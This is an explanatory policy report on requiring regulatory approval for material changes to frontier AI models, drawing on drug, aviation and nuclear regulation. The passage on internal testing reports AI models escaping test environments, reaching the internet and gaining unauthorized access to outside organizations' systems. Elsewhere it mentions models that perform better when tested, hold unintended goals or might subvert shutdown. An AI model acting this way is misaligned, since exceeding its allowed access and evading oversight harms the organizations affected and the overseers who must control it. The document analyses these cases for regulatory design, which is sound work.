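# Approval of Material Changes to Frontier AI Systems: Designs Borrowed from Other Regulated Sectors

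## What it means to approve a change to a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. After building one, developers continue to train it, connect it to new tools, rewrite its standing instructions and swap in new versions. Some oversight proposals would require developers to get permission before making the riskier changes, as nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers already must before certain alterations. A *material change* is one large or risky enough that a rule treats it differently from routine changes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes are material and who should make that decision.

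### Permission, and the rules that stop short of it

These proposals use *approval regulation*, which makes an activity unlawful until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. They identify its core powers as making a firm test its product and using the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which bases its design for AI regulation mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types, defines approval regulation in almost the same way and notes that some industries require approval before development as well as before sale.

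Each power strengthens the other. A regulator that needs a test result before it can decide can dictate how the firm runs the test. A firm that expects the regulator to judge its product more strictly than it would itself will test more. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, not from the agency's decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

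Four other kinds of rule often get mixed up with this one:

- Under notification, a developer tells an authority what it is doing and carries on without waiting for an answer.
- Disclosure puts information in front of the public or the state. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has large developers publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state gets a document and no veto. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the bargain: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims.
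- An audit has an outsider compare a company's conduct with a standard. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, reports. A bad finding stops a release only if some other rule gives it that effect.
- Liability leaves the developer free to act and makes it pay if harm follows.

These approaches can be combined. The FDA approves drugs, but it also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and regulates advertising, and patients can still sue manufacturers.

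Recall powers are harder to classify. *Certified Safe* argues that any regulator able to recall a product controls its release in practice, and is therefore already an approval regulator. This seems too strong. Under a recall power, a product is lawful until an official finds a problem and acts, whereas an approval requirement makes it unlawful until an official is satisfied. If the agency is slow, short of staff or badly informed, the resulting harm falls on the public under recall and on the developer under approval.

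An approval requirement works like a notification requirement in practice if a product may go ahead once a deadline passes and the regulator is too overworked to decide in time. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

In China, it can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is filing a notice or applying for a license. Companies must file public-facing generative AI services with regulators before launch. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms now merely register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, which would make the filing a license. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, presents both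 readings and, after interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes procedures that are poorly formalized and keep changing. Whether a company may launch without a response from the regulator matters more than what the statute calls the procedure.

As of December 2026, neither the United States, the European Union nor China requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. China comes closest, since it requires a filing before public launch. The EU's AI Act relies on notification, risk assessment and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The US federal government offers only voluntary review before release, under a June 2026 order whose Federal Register text disclaims any mandatory licensing. A pending House bill would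 require review of new and substantially modified models, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what to pass.

### Why later changes are a different problem

When a regulator first approves a product, it decides whether the product is safe enough. When the product later changes, the regulator already has evidence about it and must decide how much of that evidence still applies. This requires an *approved baseline*, the documented state of the system that the regulator last accepted. It also requires a materiality test to determine which changes go to the regulator, and someone to apply that test.

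In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug already in wide use against strep infections. Its laboratory checked the new product for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and its staff judged it fit for sale. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* uses the case to explain why Congress passed the 1938 drug law. The case also shows that a new ingredient can make a product deadly even when the active drug is unchanged, and that a company's own staff can miss the danger.

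For medicines, the baseline is easy to identify. Carpenter and Ezell put an identifiable unit first among the conditions that let the FDA's system work, and they locate that unit in the molecule even more than the firm. Regulators can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. They can pool evidence about an AI model only as far as its versions are comparable. Once somebody trains the model further or builds it into new software, regulators may not learn much about the new version from incident reports about the old one. Conversely, a model trained from scratch on similar data with a similar design may differ very little from its predecessor. A version number therefore doesn't establish whether evidence about one version applies to another.

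The comparison must also be with the system as the regulator last accepted it, not with the previous version. Otherwise a developer could make a large change through a series of minor ones.

The regulator also has to find out about the change. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator can end up deciding on partial information, including one where it knows the original model well but never sees the modified one. China's system comes close to this. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filings and found that the registries track families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, are quite different releases but appear as a single "DeepSeek" entry. One of the registries was meant to track updates, but only a few developers updated their filings between 2022 and 2023. Chinese regulators therefore screen the first product but mostly don't see later changes.

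Drug regulators also have trouble getting companies to complete the research they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research after approval.

*Certified Safe* presents an optimistic view of approval regulation, partly because so few models are large enough to need approval that the regulator's caseload stays small. This argument works for first approvals but not for changes, because developers can change each model many times. If the test of materiality is loose enough to include minor changes, a regulator overseeing five models might face hundreds of decisions a year.

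### How developers make and alter a model

A model's *weights* are an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, stored in what is effectively a single computer file. *Certified Safe* stresses that a thief who copies this file ends up in the same position as someone who spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model.

The first large training run, called pre-training, produces the initial weights. The training software feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. During the run, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at one moment. The developer can use a checkpoint to resume work after a hardware failure or to measure the model's abilities before the run ends. *Certified Safe* recommends using such measurements to learn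 how predictable a model's progress is.

*Post-training* is the training that follows. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can write and run programs. A developer can repeat it many times on the same base model.

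*Internal deployment* means use of a model inside the company that built it, before a public release or without one. Release can mean a chat product, paid access for other companies' software, or publication of the weights. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over later changes, because anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a copy.

After release, the developer keeps working on the system around the model. It adds tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. It writes scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and divides long tasks into parts. It also adjusts safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. None of these changes requires altering the weights, as the table shows.

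| Step | Does it alter the weights? | What an approved baseline would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| First large training run | It creates them | Planned size of the run, data, security measures |
| Post-training | Yes | A fingerprint of the weights file, and test results for that exact file |
| Switch to another checkpoint | It puts a different set into use | The same fingerprint |
| Internal deployment | No | Who uses the model, and which systems it can reach |
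| Release | No | Permitted users and form of access |
| New tools or scaffolding | No | The tools, and the model's permissions in each |
| New safeguards | Not if they are separate filters; yes if the developer trains the model to refuse | Versions of the filters, and tests of the whole system |
| New system prompt | No | The text |

The fingerprint in the table is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice it changes if even one number in the file does. It makes it easy to check whether a model's weights have changed, but is little help alone in judging whether a change matters. A trivial round of fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and so does one that strips out the model's safety training. The fingerprint stays the same, however, when a model used only in a chat window is given permission to run commands on a company's servers. Carpenter and Ezell recognize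 that risk can be altered by changing either a model's parameters or the scaffolding around it. Chinese practice leans toward focusing on the weights. According to a law firm's article, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, new prompts and workflows normally leave a filing intact, while substantial fine-tuning may require a new one.

Risk can also change when the developer has altered nothing. *Certified Safe* notes that new behaviors can appear after release because a much larger and more varied group of people starts using the model. Rules about changes will not catch these behaviors, which is one reason drug and aircraft regulators keep monitoring products they have already approved.

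Requiring approval only at release would be too late to prevent some of the danger. A drug that fails in development threatens hardly anyone, but someone could still steal an unreleased model, or staff could misuse it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for certain modifications after pre-training, or for running the data center where a company trains and stores its models. Existing laws differ on the stage before release. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the National Law Review. China's filing rules exempt research and internal use, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026).

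### FLOP, the usual measure of size

Rules that single out the largest models mostly do it by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into the weights. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. It is a count of work done and not a speed. For language models a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

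where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with one trillion weights, all of them active, that trains on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster that sustained 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds for this, or about twelve days.

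The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most demanding class if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute thresholds are appealing because compute is easy to measure and verify, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so everyone knows early whether the rule applies. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less compute, and a fixed threshold starts to miss them.

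Training compute is an even weaker measure for judging changes. It can show how much training went into an update, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used it that way, with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. But it misses changes that require no training, such as adding a tool, expanding permissions or removing a filter.

### Who decides

Somebody has to hold a proposed change up against the baseline and say whether it is material, and somebody has to say whether it may go ahead. Regulated industries have several answers, and proposals for AI draw on all of them:

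- In self-assessment, the developer decides whether its own change needs permission, and keeps records of why.
- Under a predetermined change control plan, the regulator approves a set of future changes and the tests for them once, and the developer may then make any change that passes.
- Prior approval means that the regulator rules on each material change, and the change waits until the answer is yes.
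- A staged permit sets hold points, where work stops until the regulator lets it continue, and attaches limits that the developer must keep to in between.
- With delegated certification, an auditor or other private body, or sometimes the company's own staff, does the checking on the regulator's behalf.
- Continuous supervision places officials in or close to the company, with broad rights to information and the power to step in at any time.

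## Choosing what the regulator approves

A law could require approval of a training run, a checkpoint, internal deployment, public release, the developer's safety policy or the developer itself. The choice determines how much the regulator can know when it decides and how much harm it can still prevent by refusing. A regulator that decides later in a model's life has better evidence but can prevent less harm, because more has already happened.

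### Fixed things with a stated use

In the older regimes, it is easy to identify what the regulator approves. A nuclear reactor produces power at one site, and altering it leaves other reactors unchanged. An aircraft type is a design that every plane built under it must match, and its certificate sets the conditions in which those planes may fly. A drug is a molecule that the regulator approves for listed medical conditions.

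Model weights are easy to copy and retrain, and the same file can help a student with algebra or a criminal with malware. Their risk can also change after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a drug already on the market rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, whereas a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. They think frontier AI is more like the bank's product, since a safe model can become dangerous when someone finds a way around its safeguards.

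A data center is large, expensive and hard to hide, unlike the model file it produces. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

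| Object of approval | Evidence at that moment | What a refusal could still prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Plans, forecasts, security arrangements | Any harm that needs the new weights to exist | Dangers that later training or tools add; runs too small to need permission |
| Checkpoint | Measurements of an unfinished model | Further training and wider access to that version | Accidents in the training and testing so far |
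| Internal deployment | Tests of a working model, and a list of the systems it will reach | Harm from staff use, or from using the model to build its successor | Theft of the weights; escapes during the tests |
| Public release | Full test results and a record of internal use | Misuse by customers and strangers | Everything that happens before release |
| Safety policy | The text of the developer's commitments | Weaker tests or safeguards than the developer promised | Breaches of the policy, and dangers its authors didn't foresee |
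| Developer | Security, staffing, finances and past conduct | Development by a company unfit to do it | A bad decision about one model; companies outside the rule |

### Testing the drug analogy

Carpenter and Ezell make four claims about an "FDA for AI":

1. FDA-style regulation links compulsory tests to a veto over some or all of a firm's research and development.
2. It assumes that the regulator can identify the product and the firm, measure the risks, observe what the firm does and stop unapproved activity.
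3. Frontier AI doesn't fit all of those assumptions.
4. Policymakers can overcome some of the gaps by experimenting and learning, including from lighter kinds of AI regulation.

The definition is sound and useful for sorting bills. A 2025 Senate bill, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting their duties to a federal testing program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's definition of an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The prohibition does not depend on how the system scores. Because the bill makes testing compulsory but gives the regulator no veto, it falls short of approval regulation.

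The assumptions are real, but drug law created several of the conditions they describe. Regulators know when a company is testing a drug because the company needs registered status for the drug before testing begins. Selling a drug secretly is difficult partly because insurers pay only for listed products. The 1906 drug law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not veto them beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that such conditions developed alongside the regulator, which weakens any argument that AI must satisfy them before regulation starts. A law could make training runs easier to observe by requiring developers to register them. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works best with few firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier AI firms in the United States.

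Drug approval is least suited to AI when it comes to measuring risk. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have standard ways to measure it, and large trials let them estimate how often it occurs. AI regulators may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

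This is probably their most important objection, as they say themselves, but it has lost some force since 2024 in one area. AI systems have now broken into real computer networks, so regulators can study actual cases of unauthorized intrusion. There is still no comparable record for AI-assisted biological weapons.

Drug regulators learned from disasters that killed many people but left the country able to write a better law. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the most severe AI risks might not leave that opportunity. They make a good case against copying the FDA's procedures now, but they don't show that requiring permission is unworkable, and they say that nothing in their analysis is an impossibility result.

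### Public release

Approving each model's release is the option closest to drug approval. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review of every new frontier model before its launch in the United States. Reviewers would decide only whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not launch. The review would draw on classified information. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first, and decisions to block or release it would be as temporary and reversible as possible.

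The evidence is better at release than at any earlier stage, because the model exists, evaluators can attack it with its safeguards in place, and the company's staff may have used it for months. Refusal also doesn't have to be final, since in Belfield's version of a release gate the regulator could instead require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Sexton considers two possible reviewers, a licensed private auditor and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates models when developers volunteer them. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and he wants at least $100 million. He accepts that a government reviewer might be slow, since developers release models every few months and agencies can take years. He also accepts that a president could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety, and gives the example of a June 2026 export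 order that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around its safeguards.

The memo is less clear about how strong the power should be. Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government a standing veto over which models reach the market, and adds that the government already has one. But a mandatory review that a model must pass is a veto, whatever its purpose, and Sexton should call it one. It is reasonable to want that veto written into law and tied to evidence, as he does.

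He also wants evaluation to continue after release, but doesn't specify which updates to an approved model would require a new decision. Without such a rule, a developer could get approval for a model in July and release a much more capable version under the same product name in October.

### Use and testing inside the company

Review at release rests on the assumption that the serious danger begins when outsiders get the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the models also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems from test environments run by outside firms.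 Meta reported a similar case after a configuration error gave one of its models internet access.

A release review would not have prevented any of this, because the harm came from testing. This is awkward for approval regulation, which works by making companies test more. Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous, so a regulator that requires them also has to set rules for where and how companies run them.

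Security requirements for training may be among the easier rules to agree on. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI regulation in general but considers these requirements the least controversial of the current proposals. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to attack its own defenses. Even so, in September an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company paused some training.

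Permission for internal deployment would come after the first tests and before staff use the model. It could stop a company from giving an unreliable model access to its own systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a model that has goals its developer didn't intend and that the company uses to build new models, update old ones or watch for security breaches. A fault in that model could spread well beyond it. They also imagine a company that uses a model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the people and software around the model.

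Lorica reports proposals to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. He finds this practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research, because public use may reveal little about what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. That objection seems right, and such a rule would also expose the public to the model first to protect the laboratory.

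For internal use, the permission should therefore cover a model together with its access, but approving one model at a time may still be too narrow. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological threats and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass review alone, but a developer that connects them creates a risk that neither review examined.

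The law also has to define when internal deployment starts. If testing doesn't count as deployment, the developer needs no permission for the activity that led to the July intrusion. If every test counts, the regulator must approve a model before it has the test results it needs to judge the model. The regulator could avoid both problems by approving the test environment first and the model's wider use later.

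### Checkpoints

A regulator could require a decision earlier, partway through training. Belfield lists independent evaluations throughout training as a possible next step for national regulation. These would give the regulator measurements instead of forecasts while stopping could still save the developer money and time.

The measurements are hard to interpret. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training, and may sometimes be indeterminate until it ends. Bad results are therefore stronger evidence than good ones. If a half-trained model can already carry out serious cyberattacks, the regulator has a reason to stop the run, but if it can't, the regulator has learned little about what another two months of training will produce.

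Approving each checkpoint would be impractical, since developers go back to an earlier one whenever a run fails. It makes more sense to approve continuing a run past a planned point, as *Certified Safe* proposes with its staged permissions. The regulator would also have to fix the tests and their dates in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under regulation.

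### The training run

A regulator would decide whether to permit training before the weights exist, so a refusal could prevent their theft, misuse and escape. Belfield sets out a gradual route to this kind of approval. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the abilities and risks they expected, their information security and their testing plans. Eventually each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. It would go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

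Regulators would use training compute to decide which runs need approval, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Belfield expects few cases because only a handful of companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Governments could enforce the rule by denying large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight. In one proposal he cites, auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors could run this check without seeing what the chip was computing.

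However, the regulator would have to rely on a forecast, so it could block a harmless run or approve one that turns out badly. Belfield argues that the burden on developers would be small, since they already assess risks when they plan an expensive run and would only have to share the results. That is plausible for a risk assessment but much less so for prior approval, because thousands of costly chips might sit idle while officials decided.

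A bigger difficulty is that large training runs may no longer be the source of the danger. Belfield assumes that more compute and data will keep producing better models, and acknowledges that his scenarios are much less compelling if they don't. Ball and Ramakrishnan use OpenAI's o1 as evidence that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. Released in September 2024, o1 improved sharply on earlier models in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning and by using more computation on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, but almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by California's proposed SB 1047.

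Even counting the compute is contentious. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data or to run failed experiments. They also ask what happens if a regulated model produces a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold. Each question has several defensible answers, so a developer could choose the one that keeps its model just under the threshold.

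### Authorization to develop advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further than approval of single runs. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

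Press accounts differ on what would need permission after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes federal approval before developers could deploy advanced systems. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes permits that laboratories would need to work on advanced AI at all. A company could train a model and test it internally while it waited for deployment approval, but a permit requirement for the work itself could stop it from starting.

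Wilkins also reports that laboratories would have to open their digital and physical infrastructure to the new department, whose head would define "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as technology changed. An adjustable threshold addresses the complaint that fixed compute limits go out of date. It also lets one official decide which companies need a permit, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

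To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to infer a forbidden ability before it appeared, from the same uncertain measurements as at a checkpoint. The early September summary covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The provision on modification matters for regulating changes because it judges a model partly by what it could become. A later release, Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, omits that provision and refers to exceeding human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

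### The safety policy

Frontier developers publish policies that state which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how they will test for those abilities and what they will do if they find them. In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if technology outpaced its safeguards, as quoted in a September 2026 release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, loosened that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

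The loosening of the pause was public, but many other changes to such policies are harder to find. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of safety policies from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. He then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

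Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134, they referred only to the commitment or its general type, without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Under the stricter standard, which counts both groups as omitted, the rate is 64%.

Excluding new commitments, Zhu found 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, and 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where companies had published an account, they did not mention 70% of these changes under the strict standard, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

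Anthropic's rewrite from version 2.2 to 3.0 made 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Of the 86, 58 were silent under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. The company explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, more than any other developer, but not for this one.

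These figures need some caution because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and the only human coder was the author, Zhu, who settled the disputed cases. The models often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. The strict rate falls to 49% if changes are counted by policy section instead of by individual commitment. The finding that most changes weaken commitments is more reliable. On a sample where the study's own coding put the share at 85%, coding by two other Claude models gave 77% and 78%. These findings don't show that companies meant to hide anything.

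California requires large developers to publish a materially modified policy, with a justification, within 30 days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days and explain how and why the policy changed. Neither requires prior approval. Zhu proposes a list of every material change and its direction, which would also require disclosure rather than approval.

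The regulator should arguably go further when an approval relies on the company's policy. Suppose a regulator lets a company use a model internally because the company's policy promises to withdraw the model if it fails a certain test. The company could remove the basis for the permission by deleting that promise, without changing the model. The policy should then be part of the approved baseline, and deleting the promise should need permission. Otherwise, an auditor who reads only the current text will accept each weaker version as the new standard.

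Companies may commit to less if they can't easily withdraw a commitment. Requiring permission only for changes that weaken a commitment would reduce the delay for improvements, though some changes strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another. After approving a policy, the regulator still has to find out whether the company follows it.

### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending to decide whether it is regulated. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that legislators can follow company spending more easily than changes in training methods, and that the threshold would need revising less often. It would also exempt small startups.

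Some dangers aren't tied to any particular model. A foreign government could steal an important training method and use it to build its own systems. A poorly vetted employee could sabotage safety-critical software. A company could quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. A regulator that reviews only models would not normally have reason to ask about any of these.

However, they offer a rule only for deciding which companies the law covers. They leave open what those companies would have to do, so the proposal is compatible with anything from reporting to strict controls. A regulator could go further and approve the company itself, for example by requiring it to hold a license before developing frontier models. The regulator would base that decision on the company's security, staffing and record, and much of this evidence would be available before the first large training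 run.

A license is a poor tool for decisions about individual updates. Revoking a license might shut down a service that hundreds of millions of people use, so a regulator would hesitate to revoke one over a single doubtful update. Banking regulators have standing oversight and smaller sanctions for this reason. A spending threshold also misses a small team that fine-tunes published weights into something dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell think cheaper development could bring many smaller organizations into the field, though they also see reasons to expect a few dominant firms.

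A law can use one rule to select companies and another to decide what needs approval. It could cover every developer above $1 billion but require approval only when one of them starts a very large run, gives a model access to the systems that train its successor, or weakens a safety commitment that an earlier approval relied on. The law would then not need to define a frontier model by its compute to determine whom to regulate, and the regulator could time its decisions according to the harm it was trying to prevent.

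## Drawing the line between material and minor changes

A developer might change a frontier system several times a month after a regulator approves it. To determine which changes go back to the regulator, the law needs a trigger, meaning a checkable fact about the change. It also needs a consequence, such as a report, a new assessment or a request for permission. There are four main kinds of trigger.

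| Trigger | How to measure it | Earliest it can fire | How a developer could stay just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added | Chips multiplied by running time, or an estimate from model size and data | Before training starts, from the plan | Shift work into activities that the rule doesn't count |
| Capability measured | Scores on agreed tests | Once there is a model to test | Test with weaker tools or fewer attempts than users will have |
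| Use or access altered | Comparison of users, tools and permissions with the approved list | When the developer plans the change | Describe the approved use so broadly that it covers later ones |
| Safeguards altered | Version records, and the share of attacks that succeed | When the developer plans the change | Keep the filter but loosen its settings |

The change triggers now in force in the EU and the American states lead to reports or assessments, never to a request for permission. Developers have so far had little reason to dispute exactly where the thresholds are, but they would have much more if crossing one could delay a product.

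### Compute added

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer. A second company that trains the model further may become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test, under which the second company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, in ways the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

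If one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another company licenses it, the second company reaches the line at 10²⁶ FLOP of further training. Just above that amount, the second company must document its modification. Because the original model belongs to the Act's most demanding class, the company must also notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. At 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it has none of these duties under the test.

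The one-third line is imprecise because the Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%. If the original developer reports 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10²⁶, which would put the line between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁶.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is one-thirtieth of the line in the example. Its legal position could therefore depend on whether it can credibly estimate the training compute of somebody else's model.

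The guidelines also settle some of the accounting questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Compute used to generate private training data counts, even if the developer discards most of the data. The total excludes compute used for failed experiments, safety evaluations, and training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A company could exploit the distillation exclusion by spending most of its compute on a separate parent model and then distilling that model into the licensed one.

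A bigger gap for an approval regime is that the test doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything that developer does after starting the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the first company in the example added 10²⁶ FLOP itself, or ten times that, it would legally still have the same model. It would have to keep assessing the model's risks, with more thorough checks at intervals and before key decisions. That works for a law based on continuing duties, but an approval regime has to define when the developer must stop and seek approval.

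Even for outside companies, the compute threshold may matter less than it seems to. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents modifiers as becoming providers only when they exceed the one-third threshold. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* stresses that the figure is indicative, and that the overarching question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The difference matters for modifications that undo safety training. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on a million tokens can be enough to remove many of its refusals, yet it takes only about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 17 million times less than the threshold in the example. The broader test could cover such a change, which the compute threshold would almost never catch. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the compute test and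 calls it primarily forward-looking.

California's SB 53 instead uses compute to determine which models it covers. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through updates. A separate phrase, discussed below, determines which updates need a new report.

Developers have used compute to schedule their own tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of *effective compute*, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase. Starting from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with no improvement in methods, the next tests would come at totals of 6, 12 and 18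 × 10²⁶ respectively, while the Commission's one-third line would come at 4 × 10²⁶. All three companies have since rewritten these policies. In the original versions, reaching the interval triggered testing, and stronger safeguards or a pause followed only if the results were bad enough.

### Why better tools and longer thinking escape

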